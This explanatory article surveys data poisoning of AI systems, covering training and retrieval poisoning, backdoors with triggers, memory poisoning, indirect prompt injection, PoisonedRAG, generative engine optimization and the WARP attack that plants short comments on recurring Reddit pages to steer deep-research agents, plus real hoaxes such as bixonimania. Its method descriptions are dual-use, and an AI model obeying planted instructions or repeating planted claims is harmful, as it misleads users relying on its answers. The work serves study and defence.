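# Data poisoning of AI systems, from planted web text to images, audio and video

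## What is data poisoning, and where can planted content enter an AI system?

Data poisoning means planting content in the data an AI system learns from or looks up, to change what the system does. The content can be a false news story, a flattering page about one's own product, a doctored photograph or a sound recording. Systems that take in material from the open web are the most exposed, because almost anyone can publish there.

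Most of the well-known cases concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. Many products then add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with it. Most people encounter RAG as AI search, in which a chatbot or search feature fetches web pages and writes an answer with citations.

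Training poisoning plants content in the training set and so changes the model's parameters. Retrieval poisoning plants content in documents that the software fetches when a user asks a question, and it doesn't change the model.

### One false page, two routes

Suppose the maker of the Tarnwick, a fictional water filter, puts up a web page claiming that the filter came first in an independent laboratory test that never took place.

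The first entry point is training. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, copies the Tarnwick page into a collection that an AI developer will train on. The developer's software removes duplicates, obvious spam and badly garbled text. If the page survives, it becomes a few hundred words among trillions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer still has to train, tune, test and release the model, so months will usually pass before anyone can ask it a question. When somebody asks which filter to buy, the answer may describe the Tarnwick as a test winner. It will carry no link, because training leaves no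 record of which page supplied which claim. However, one page among so many may well leave no usable trace in the model.

AI search works much faster. A search engine's crawler finds the page and adds it to the index within hours. When a user asks which filter removes the most lead, the software turns the question into a search. Some systems match words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or pictures. Similar items have similar embeddings, so a page about lead in jug filters can match a question about safe tap water even if the two share few words. Sites compete to be among the handful of pages from which the software gives the model passages. The model then writes a summary that cites the maker's page. If the maker deletes the page the next morning, the claim drops out of new answers once the index is updated.

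When an AI system fetches web pages to answer questions, planted content can reach its answers within a day. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal site that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Probably hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the stunt is weak evidence of what happens when planted content competes with good sources.

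The same page can also enter through both search and training. OpenAI lets site owners allow or block its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and its training crawler, GPTBot, separately. If an owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A page that ChatGPT cites today may therefore already be in the data collected for a future model, and taking the page down would not remove that copy.

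Standards bodies disagree on how much of this counts as data poisoning, so two documents may use the term differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for attacks in which the adversary controls part of the training data, and they classify a poisoned RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, is broader and also covers data that a system converts into embeddings. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives retrieval its own entry, *RAG Poisoning*.

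### Backdoors, fine-tuning data and stored memories

The Tarnwick's maker wants every customer to see the false claim, but other attackers want to keep the effect hidden. They can poison training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels that makes the model put any picture containing it in the attacker's chosen category. In a language model, it might be a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals. OWASP warns that backdoors are hard to test for, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears and the tester does not know what to try. Further training does not reliably remove them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a ready-made model survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

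Poisoned content can also enter during fine-tuning. After training a model on web text, developers train it further on much smaller, chosen datasets, such as example answers written by people or human judgements about which of two answers is better. Some developers collect this material from large numbers of contributors, any of whom can submit poisoned examples. Because the datasets are small, each example presumably has more influence than a web page does. Instead of poisoning data, an attacker can also publish a tampered model for others to download and build on, which Vassilev and colleagues treat separately as model poisoning.

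All of this applies to other media too. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, can learn from planted pictures or receive them through a search, much as a chatbot can with planted web pages.

The newest entry point is an assistant's memory. Many chatbots now keep notes about a user, such as preferred formats or current projects, and give them to the model in later conversations. MITRE's *Memory*, another entry in its catalogue, covers attacks that slip false notes or hostile instructions into this store. Memory poisoning resembles retrieval poisoning in that the model's parameters do not change, but the planted text stays in one person's account. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying it as marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that aimed to make an assistant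 remember a company as a trusted source. The companies had typically hidden the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything. It noted that effectiveness varied by product and over time. Security specialists worry about the delay between planting a note and its effect. David Kasabji of the IT firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that an assistant may recall and act on a planted note weeks later, in a conversation unconnected to the attacker. Users who think to check can easily remove planted notes, because most assistants let them view and delete stored memories.

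The entry points differ most in how hard it is to undo the damage:

| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning through web text | The model's parameters | As long as the model stays in use, and longer if its successor trains on the same page | Retrain without the page, or try to remove its influence by adjusting the parameters |
| Training poisoning through fine-tuning data | The parameters of the fine-tuned model | Until the developer replaces that model | Return to the earlier model and fine-tune again on clean data |
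| Retrieval poisoning | The documents that the system can fetch | As long as the page stays in the index and the system keeps choosing it | Remove the page, block the site or let better pages displace it |
| Memory poisoning | One user's stored notes | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note or clear the memory |

A developer can repair a model poisoned by web text in two ways. Retraining from scratch is thorough, but the developer has to pay for the training again. Adjusting the model's parameters after training, which researchers call approximate unlearning, costs less but gives weaker assurance that the poisoned text no longer influences the model. Approximate unlearning also requires the developer to know which page to remove.

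Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. The figure depends heavily on what a paper counts as a case and as a success. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories in personal assistants by sending each a single email. They report success rates of 87.5% (49 of 56 cases) on OpenClaw, an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4 in this test, and 71.4% (40 of 56) on an assistant built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit. An email counted as a success only if the assistant stored the false memory, showed the user no sign of it, and later behaved differently because of it. If storing the memory had been enough, the rates would have been at least as high. The attacker was also well prepared, using an email-writing model trained against a local imitation of such assistants.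 Another team's 90% on another task could easily describe a weaker attack. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because papers do not share assumptions and methods.

### Hallucination, prompt injection and search spam

A model can also give a false answer without being poisoned, by hallucinating, which means producing a false statement with no source behind it. A chatbot that credits the Tarnwick with a prize nobody ever wrote about has hallucinated, whereas one that repeats a false claim from the maker's page has relied on a bad source. *When the Internet Lies to AI* (Ferdinand, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hoax from June 2026. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonAI spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's Search Assist presented it as fact, relying on Reddit posts, a fake local news site and some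 unrelated content. Ferdinand, who heads a security operations centre, notes that the system did not necessarily invent anything and that there is no evidence that the model's parameters had changed.

With AI search, a reader can usually open the citation to check whether a false claim came from a web page or was hallucinated. Training poisoning is much harder to tell from hallucination, because an unsourced falsehood looks the same whether the model learned it from a planted page or hallucinated it. Few developers publish enough about their training data for an outsider to check.

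Prompt injection is more closely related to data poisoning. The planted text is an instruction, whereas in the Tarnwick case it is a claim. The maker would be attempting prompt injection if the page also contained a line, perhaps invisible to human visitors, telling AI assistants to recommend the filter. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads through the same channel, so it may treat a command inside a document as one from the user. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the command arrives through a web page, an email or a file.

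The distinction matters to defenders because software can scan a page for text that looks like instructions to a machine, but a made-up laboratory result looks like an ordinary sentence. Real attacks do not always fit one category. MITRE's entry on RAG poisoning includes both misleading information and malicious instructions, and the buttons that Microsoft found contain an instruction whose only purpose is to store a claim.

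Search spammers push a page up the rankings so that people will click on it. Someone poisoning AI search needs no human visitors, provided that the software fetches the page and the model repeats its claim. The same page can serve both purposes, since AI search relies on search indexes. But AI search changes how the claim looks to the reader. Ferdinand notes that a rumour on a forum comes with warning signs, such as anonymous accounts and clumsy writing, while an AI answer restates it in neutral, tidy prose with references.

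The press tends to call all of these things "poisoning". TechRadar's *If someone can inject instructions or spurious facts into your AI's memory* applies the word to Microsoft's memory prompts and introduces them through "SEO poisoning", the manipulation of search rankings. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, discusses Germain's hot-dog page. Its title names the wrong route, since a day is far too short for a developer to train and release a new model. An anonymous comment beneath the post, dated 25 February, reproduces an answer from the chatbot Grok that already describes Germain's article as a deliberate fake, presumably because the search results by then included reports of the stunt.

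## How does a planted web text become a cited source in an AI answer?

The maker of the Tarnwick jug filter puts its invented laboratory result online, and somebody later asks an AI search product which jug filter removes the most lead. The product goes through several steps before it gives a cited answer, and the maker's page can drop out at any of them.

### From question to citation

Much of the research builds on the description of AI search in *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which was modelled on Bing Chat as it worked at the time. In this description, a language model first breaks the user's question into several simpler search queries, and each query gets its own ranked list of pages. The software may then give the answering model summaries of the top pages instead of their text. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies,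 adds an earlier step in which the product decides whether to search at all. If the model answers from its parameters alone, a page published last week can't affect the answer.

Some systems give the model only snippets, the two dozen or so words that a search engine shows beneath each link, instead of whole pages. A claim then reaches the model only if it appears in the snippet, where it makes up much of what the model reads from that page.

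A model cites sources because its developer gives it standing instructions to do so. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reproduces one set of these instructions, which require the model to use only the search results supplied, write in an unbiased, journalistic tone, and follow every sentence with a citation to a result that fully supports it. They also require a correct answer, but a model limited to the search results has little to check them against.

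In practice, citations support the text less reliably than the instructions require. Martinez recounts a 2023 audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they followed. Those are old products, and current ones may do better. The sources also change from one run to the next. In a 45-day study of four AI search products, which Martinez also describes, the overlap between the sources cited on different days was only about 0.34 to 0.42 (shared sources divided by all the sources in either list). Repeating a question within 24 hours gave similar figures. A screenshot of a chatbot citing a planted page therefore shows that it happened once, but is weak evidence of how often other users would see it.

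### The two tests a planted text must pass

The software has to fetch the planted text, and the text then has to influence the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) called these the retrieval and generation conditions and built an attack to meet both.

The researchers used a RAG system that searches a fixed database. The system scores each text by how similar its embedding is to the question's and gives the five highest-scoring texts to the model. A planted text meets the retrieval condition if it is among those five. For the generation condition, the researchers checked whether a model gave the attacker's answer when the planted text was the only one provided. If it did, they reasoned, the text would probably also influence the answer when other texts were included.

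The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will score very well but contain no answer for the model to use. Zou and colleagues therefore combined a piece that resembles the question, to get the text fetched, with a passage of about 30 words that states the false answer as fact. In their running example, the passage says that Tim Cook has left Apple to become chief executive of OpenAI.

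The main test used 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, and GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question. The attacker planted five texts per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, knowing nothing about the retriever, the component that scores the texts. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

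The comparison attacks are good evidence that a planted text's success depends on both getting fetched and steering the model. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, planting only the question filled all five places among the fetched texts but succeeded 3% of the time. A string of characters tuned only to steer the model was never fetched and succeeded 2% of the time. The false passage without the question-like piece succeeded 69% of the time, although the system fetched only about half of the planted copies. On another collection, HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time. Plain disinformation can evidently meet both conditions without special construction if its wording is close enough to the question.

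The 97% success rate came from a test in which the system read five texts and the attacker had planted five, so about 96% of what the model read was poison and it rarely saw a source that disagreed. The success rate fell when the system read more texts or when planted texts were a minority of the five. But an attacker may not need a majority. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that plants only one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. PoisonedRAG was less successful against an agent that searched the database repeatedly and reasoned between searches, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52%.

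A bigger limitation is that Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can write to the database. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and point out that anyone can host a fake news site and that an insider can add files to a company's private collection. The insider case seems realistic. On the open web, however, publishing a page doesn't guarantee that it will be among the few the software fetches. Search engines rank pages by much more than their similarity to the question, including which other sites link to them. PoisonedRAG therefore gives strong evidence about what happens once a model reads planted text, but little about how often a model would read it.

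### What makes a model favour one page over another

Marketers also write or place content so that AI search will fetch, cite or recommend it. This is called generative engine optimization (GEO), a term from a paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had it write an answer with citations. Then they rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways and compared the answers.

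Their main measure is a page's share of the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more:

share = sum of (words in each sentence citing the page × e^(−position of the sentence ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

They then scaled the five shares to add up to 100. An untouched page scored 19.3, close to the 20 that an even split would give. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, and adding references to 24.6. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old trick for climbing search rankings, lowered it to 17.7. The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41% and is the source of the "up to 40%" that GEO agencies advertise. The figure does not mean that 40% more people will see the page or that the model is 40% more likely to recommend a product.

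Nobody required the added evidence to be true. A language model did the rewriting, and in one of the paper's examples it added a "70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots and jobs, apparently without a source. The gain in visibility doesn't seem to depend on the figures being real. An invented laboratory result, such as the Tarnwick's, has the same form as the additions that raised visibility.

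The shares have a fixed total, so when one page gains, others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. They present this as good for small publishers, but it would equally help a spammer who can get a page into fifth place.

Martinez stresses, however, that the 40% applies only to pages already among the five, and finds no technique in the 45 studies with a stable, lasting effect on whether AI search retrieves a page. Some rewrites that earn citations even make a page harder to retrieve. Aggarwal and colleagues' check on Perplexity, a commercial AI search product, didn't test retrieval either, because they uploaded the texts as files.

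Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, came closer to real conditions by publishing their pages. They invented 80 brands and made six product pages for each, an original and five versions produced by different GEO methods. All six listed the same specifications and nearly the same price. They then gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok the six addresses and had them rank the products. The page produced by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text based on how a model ranks it, ranked first for 66.3% to 76.3% of brands, compared with about 17% expected by chance. No other version came within 56 percentage points of it.

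So optimized text can still sway current products by a lot, but the result is fragile. CORE had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its weaker entries on ChatGPT's rankings. It won 73.8% of the time on ChatGPT with the addresses in one fixed order and 93.8% with the order reversed. Any two of the three products agreed on the winner for only about half to two-thirds of brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions as plain text, usually put CORE's version last, so text tuned for one model can evidently do badly with another. Kong and colleagues also used software to check the numbers in the rewritten descriptions against the specifications, and it flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the add-statistics method.

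In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) studied preference manipulation attacks, in which a web page pushes a model to pick one product over its rivals. They mostly used prompt injection, though they report that misleading claims without instructions can also work. They put up 50 pages for invented products and asked Bing Copilot for recommendations. An invented camera's recommendation rate rose from 34.0% to 59.4% with the attack, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands.

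They also looked at what happens when sellers of four competing products do this. A seller gained by attacking no matter how many of the others already had, but when they all attacked, each got fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that sellers will not stop on their own, even if the practice hurts them all.

Nestaas and colleagues did not study how a planted page gets retrieved. Their dummy pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so most of the questions named the researchers' own website. They ran one test without naming the website, using two real pages about their laboratory that already ranked in the top five for its name. One page had a footnote stating that it was the only reliable source about the laboratory, and both GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim. Bing has changed since the study measured it, because Microsoft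 added protections after the team reported the problem in March 2024.

### Pages anyone can write on, and questions few have answered

An attacker who can't get a new page into the rankings can try writing on a page that is already there. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pages that AI search cites by how hard it is to publish on them. Social platforms and personal blogs have a low barrier, news outlets and companies a medium one, and universities and governments a high one, while political parties' websites are counted separately. In September 2025, the researchers put 280 questions about party policy in Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times each.

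On Japanese questions, about 60% of citations went to the website of the political party in question. On American questions, that share was 43.9% for GPT-5, 28.1% for Claude and 27.0% for Gemini, so a larger share went to other publishers. Low-barrier pages received 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American politics. On Japanese questions, they received 19.9% of Gemini's citations and 7.2% of GPT-5's. The paper's summary gives a figure of about 30% for these pages, which describes Gemini on American politics much better than AI search in general.

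The answers also tended to match low-barrier pages less closely than official ones, sentence by sentence. The models may have relied less on the low-barrier pages, or forum posts may just need more rewording to fit into a neutral answer. The researchers' similarity score can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers planted no text themselves, so their results measure only the opportunity for poisoning.

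A planted page has the best chance in a data void, a question on which so little reliable material exists that a few pages can dominate the results. Suppose the software reads five pages. For a question about lead in tap water, the Tarnwick's page has to outrank all but four of the health agencies, testing laboratories and consumer magazines that have covered the subject. For a question about whether the Tarnwick beats some equally obscure rival, only three pages might exist, and the maker could have written two of them. The software would then fetch the maker's pages almost automatically, and the model would read little that contradicts them. PoisonedRAG reached its 97% success rate under similar conditions. Germain created a data void himself by making up the subject of his hot-dog page, which no other page covered.

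Voids form around new product names, breaking news, small organisations and oddly specific questions. There is little direct evidence of their effect, but the study by Mochizuki and colleagues offers a hint. For the small Libertarian and Constitution parties, GPT-5 took more than 90% of its citations from official party sites, while Gemini and Claude took around 40% from low-barrier pages. Gemini and Claude also relied more on platforms and news media for two smaller Japanese parties, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of official material. The largest parties also got relatively few citations to their own sites, probably because so many others write about them, but the sources cited instead were mostly news outlets, universities and governments.

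### One comment on a busy thread

Deep-research agents are programs that break a question into many searches and write a long report with references. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) reports that these searches keep returning the same few pages, so running many of them may not dilute a single bad page. Many of these pages are user-generated content, meaning pages that members of the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

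The researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 clusters. Each cluster rephrased questions about one topic, such as cancelling an internet contract, Mexican restaurants near Austin, antivirus software or dating apps for divorced men over 50. The researchers chose topics where people value advice from strangers and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general. User-generated pages made up between 16.7% and 23.4% of everything the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit.

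To find the pages worth attacking, Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence:

ρ(u; Q) = (1 ÷ |Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Recurrence, ρ, is the fraction of questions in a cluster Q for which the agent retrieves page u. Here |Q| is the number of questions in the cluster, R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and 1[…] equals 1 if u is in that set and 0 if it isn't. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson, so that video has ρ = 1. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions.

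In the attack, called WARP, the attacker looks for a page that recurs across a topic, writes a short passage that suits the whole topic, and posts it on that page as an ordinary comment or edit. The attacker doesn't need to guess how a user will phrase the question or what the agent will search for.

The researchers posted nothing on the real web. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and, whenever the chosen page was among them, added a recommendation for an invented product or service to the end of its text. If the search didn't return the page, nothing happened. This let them count separately how often the agent received the planted text and how often the report then named the invented product:

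P(mention) = P(returned) × P(mention given returned)

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. The Tarnwick's maker plants a comment on a forum thread, and 1,000 people ask a research agent about jug filters. The search returns the thread for 300 of them, and the agent names the Tarnwick in 40% of its reports to those 300, or 120 reports. If the maker improves the comment so that the agent names the filter 40% more often, the rate rises to 56% and the total to 168. If the maker instead posts the original comment on a thread that the search returns for 900 people, the total is 360.

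The formula is valid only if the model never mentions the brand without the planted text. This was true in every run, as expected for a made-up name. A model could also mention a real brand because it learned about the brand in training.

In the main experiment, the agents received only snippets, because Reddit blocks simple automated downloads. The planted text was about 13 words long. A second experiment used complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end.

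| Setting and agent | Planted text returned | Mention, when returned | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page: Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Snippet, one page: STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Snippet, one page: OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippet, three pages: Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Snippet, three pages: STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| Snippet, three pages: OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
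| Full text, three pages: Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Full text, three pages: STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Full text, three pages: OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's abstract wrongly describes its best-known figure, 38–51%, as the share of reports that cited the planted text. According to the introduction and the results, it is the share that mentioned the invented product, counting only runs in which the search returned the planted text. Over all runs, with 13 words planted on one page, 22–37% of reports mentioned the product and 34–61% cited the altered page. The abstract also describes the full-text experiment as poisoning an entire subreddit, but those results come from three pages per cluster.

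One sentence planted on one page still affected a fifth to a third of reports, which is a lot. Co-STORM was the easiest target because it puts every snippet it receives into its notes, so it cited the altered page every time the search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the passages whose embeddings best match the section it is writing, which seems to have screened out some of the planted text.

The effect was weaker with full threads, but it did not disappear. The planted words made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, and the product still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports by agents that had received them. Zhang and colleagues call this roughly comparable to the snippet attack, but they compare three full pages with one snippet. The rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower for each agent than with three snippets, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

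The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. When the search returned the planted text, STORM always named the invented roadside-assistance company but never the invented cryptocurrency. These rates rest on a small number of runs per topic, but the researchers plausibly guess that an unfamiliar breakdown service fits easily into a list of alternatives, while an unfamiliar coin looks odd beside Bitcoin. On weight-loss supplements, no agent received the planted text, because hardly any user-generated page came up repeatedly. The attack did work on restaurants in Austin, which are not a data void, so it only needs a topic where people treat forum opinion as the best available source.

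Moderators of supplement forums then reported real attempts of this kind, and the team ran a further test on 460 questions adapted from such forums. Most of the questions were about substances with little solid research behind them. Co-STORM received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named a nonexistent compound in 10%. When it did receive the text, it named a nonexistent compound 46.5% of the time, about as often as before. The more varied questions mainly made Co-STORM less likely to receive the text.

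Two of the researchers suggested why one sentence can have so much influence. Harold Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that a short text that closely resembles the question can be particularly convincing to a language model. Tingwei Zhang added that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. The experiments are consistent with both explanations but didn't isolate either effect.

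### How far the results carry over to commercial products

Some features of the experiment probably make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers chose each target page by looking at what the agents had retrieved for the same questions they then tested. An outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches, and would presumably choose worse pages some of the time. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. Other models might react differently, since Claude reacted differently from the other products in the test by Kong and colleagues. The team also didn't test whether moderators would delete the comment before a search engine indexed it. Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting and removing manipulated content. However, the placement of the planted text may have weakened the attack, because it was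 always at the end of the page, where it was least likely to be read. A real attacker might get it higher up.

Zhang and colleagues did not plant any text in ChatGPT or Google's AI search, although 404 Media introduced the research as showing that 13 words can manipulate the agents behind them. Both products search on the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't intercept the results. The only alternative was to post false recommendations on the real web, which the team considered unethical.

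The researchers could only count what the commercial agents cited when given the same 176 questions. Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages 623 times in 5,157 citations, or 12.1%, and 102 of those pages came up for more than one question in a cluster. OpenAI Deep Research cited such pages 3 times in 748. A planted Reddit comment might therefore have a fair chance of reaching Gemini's reports and almost none of reaching OpenAI's. Alternatively, OpenAI's agent may read many forum threads without citing them, in which case a planted comment could still influence its reports.

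## Do sellers, scammers and pranksters succeed in planting false answers?

They succeed at least sometimes, often with very little work, though nobody knows how many other attempts failed. Zhang and colleagues kept their false recommendations off the real web, but a journalist, a team of medical researchers, a Chinese television programme and an unknown number of sellers and swindlers have published theirs. In nearly all the documented successes, the AI system could find little else on the question.

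### The hot-dog ranking and its imitators

Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating Thomas Germain's hot-dog page within a day. He made the page after Lily Ray, a search engine optimization specialist, told him that this sort of manipulation was widespread and could be as easy as publishing an article on one's own website. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he wanted a harmless lie that people would notice. He made up a championship in South Dakota, ranked himself first, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given their permission.

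Some of the chatbots' answers included a caveat that the ranking might be a joke, so Germain added a line to the page saying it was not satire. For a while, the chatbots then seemed to take the ranking more seriously, according to the passage of his article quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. He gave no counts, and answers vary from one run to the next, so the line may have made no difference. But a similar assurance worked in the footnote test by Nestaas and colleagues.

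Germain published a second hoax, a ranking of traffic police officers by their skill with a hula hoop. The evidence for this one is stronger because someone other than Germain tested it. During the interview the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, typed the question into Google, and the AI Overview described two of the invented officers, one in Portland and one in Miami. By then Germain had published his BBC report, and Google and OpenAI had told him they knew of the problem and were working on it.

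Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to displace Germain by publishing an article in which she had won a later contest, apparently in Paris, but the chatbot still named him as champion. (Germain couldn't remember whether it was Google's or OpenAI's.) He thinks this happened because several pages about his own victory existed by then, including the BBC report, which repeated the ranking in order to expose it. If he's right, the first person to fill a data void gets an advantage over the second, and debunking the first claim can add to that advantage. But this was only one attempt, and the companies may also have changed something in the meantime.

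The hoax is a weak measure of harm because it answered a question few people were asking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line. That lack of interest made it easy to plant a false answer, but hardly anyone would have seen the answer if Germain hadn't publicised it. An attacker who wants money or influence needs a question that people do ask and that good sources have neglected.

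### A made-up eye disease

Health questions are more promising for such an attacker, and the longest-running hoax is about a health condition. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she had been explaining to students where language models get their training data and wanted a clear example that could be traced through the whole system. The team published two blog posts on Medium, the first in March 2024, and then two papers on Preprints.org, which hosts studies before peer review.

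Anyone who read the papers could have spotted the hoax. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), has a lead author whose name roughly means "lying loser". It reports a trial on fifty "made-up individuals". The acknowledgements include two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, and the listed funder is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. The "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly green to red. Participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The reference list includes a 2023 article on managing bixonimania, though nobody had used the word before March 2024.

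However, most of the jokes are in the body of the paper. The abstract looks like that of any small clinical trial, with a control group and p-values. Its main giveaways are the wavelengths and the skin types, which a layperson could easily miss. A model that received only the abstract, or part of it, would have had much less reason to be suspicious than a person who read the whole paper.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. These examples come from a report in *Nature*, which Smithsonian magazine summarises, and Futurism adds Perplexity to the list. Some of the answers followed questions that named bixonimania, and a search for that name is almost certain to find only the hoax. Others followed questions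 about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Those answers are more worrying because the user never mentioned the disease, but such questions aren't a very hard test either, since connecting eyelids with blue light is already close to the wording of the planted text.

The dates suggest that at least the early answers came from retrieval, although AI Central, a commentator's newsletter, states that AI training pipelines took in the fake papers alongside real medical literature. The first preprint went up on 26 April 2024 and the second on 6 May, so for most of April the chatbots could have found only the blog posts. Those posts were a few weeks old, too new to have influenced the answers through training. The later answers could have come by either route, since the pages stayed online long enough for developers to collect them for newer models.

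The false claim lasted a long time, though ChatGPT did not repeat it consistently. When *Nature* asked ChatGPT in March 2026, it answered that bixonimania was probably a made-up or pseudoscientific label. A few days later, according to Futurism, it answered that the disease was real. The change could be due to random variation or to a web search that ran on only one of the two occasions. Preprints.org withdrew the second paper, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report and about 23 months after the paper went online. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers around then, presumably because their searches now found articles about the hoax.

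### How the disease entered a medical journal

The hoax also fooled some scientists. In November 2024, three dermatologists in the Indian state of Haryana published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). They had examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). In the discussion, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on its mechanism was under way.

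The sentence filled a gap in the researchers' argument. Patients with mild dark circles reported an average of 3.1 hours of screen time, those with moderate ones 5.3 hours, and those with severe ones 6.6 hours. The researchers concluded that long screen time contributes to the condition, and a disease caused by blue light would have supported that conclusion. None of their measurements depended on bixonimania, however, so the planted claim changed only how they explained their results.

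*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The notice also records that the three dermatologists disagree with the decision. AI Central reports that *Nature*'s inquiry prompted the retraction, and that Osmanovic Thunström attributes the mistake to researchers using AI tools to compile references and not checking them. That's plausible, but people were citing papers they hadn't read long before chatbots existed, and the notice doesn't establish how these three references got in.

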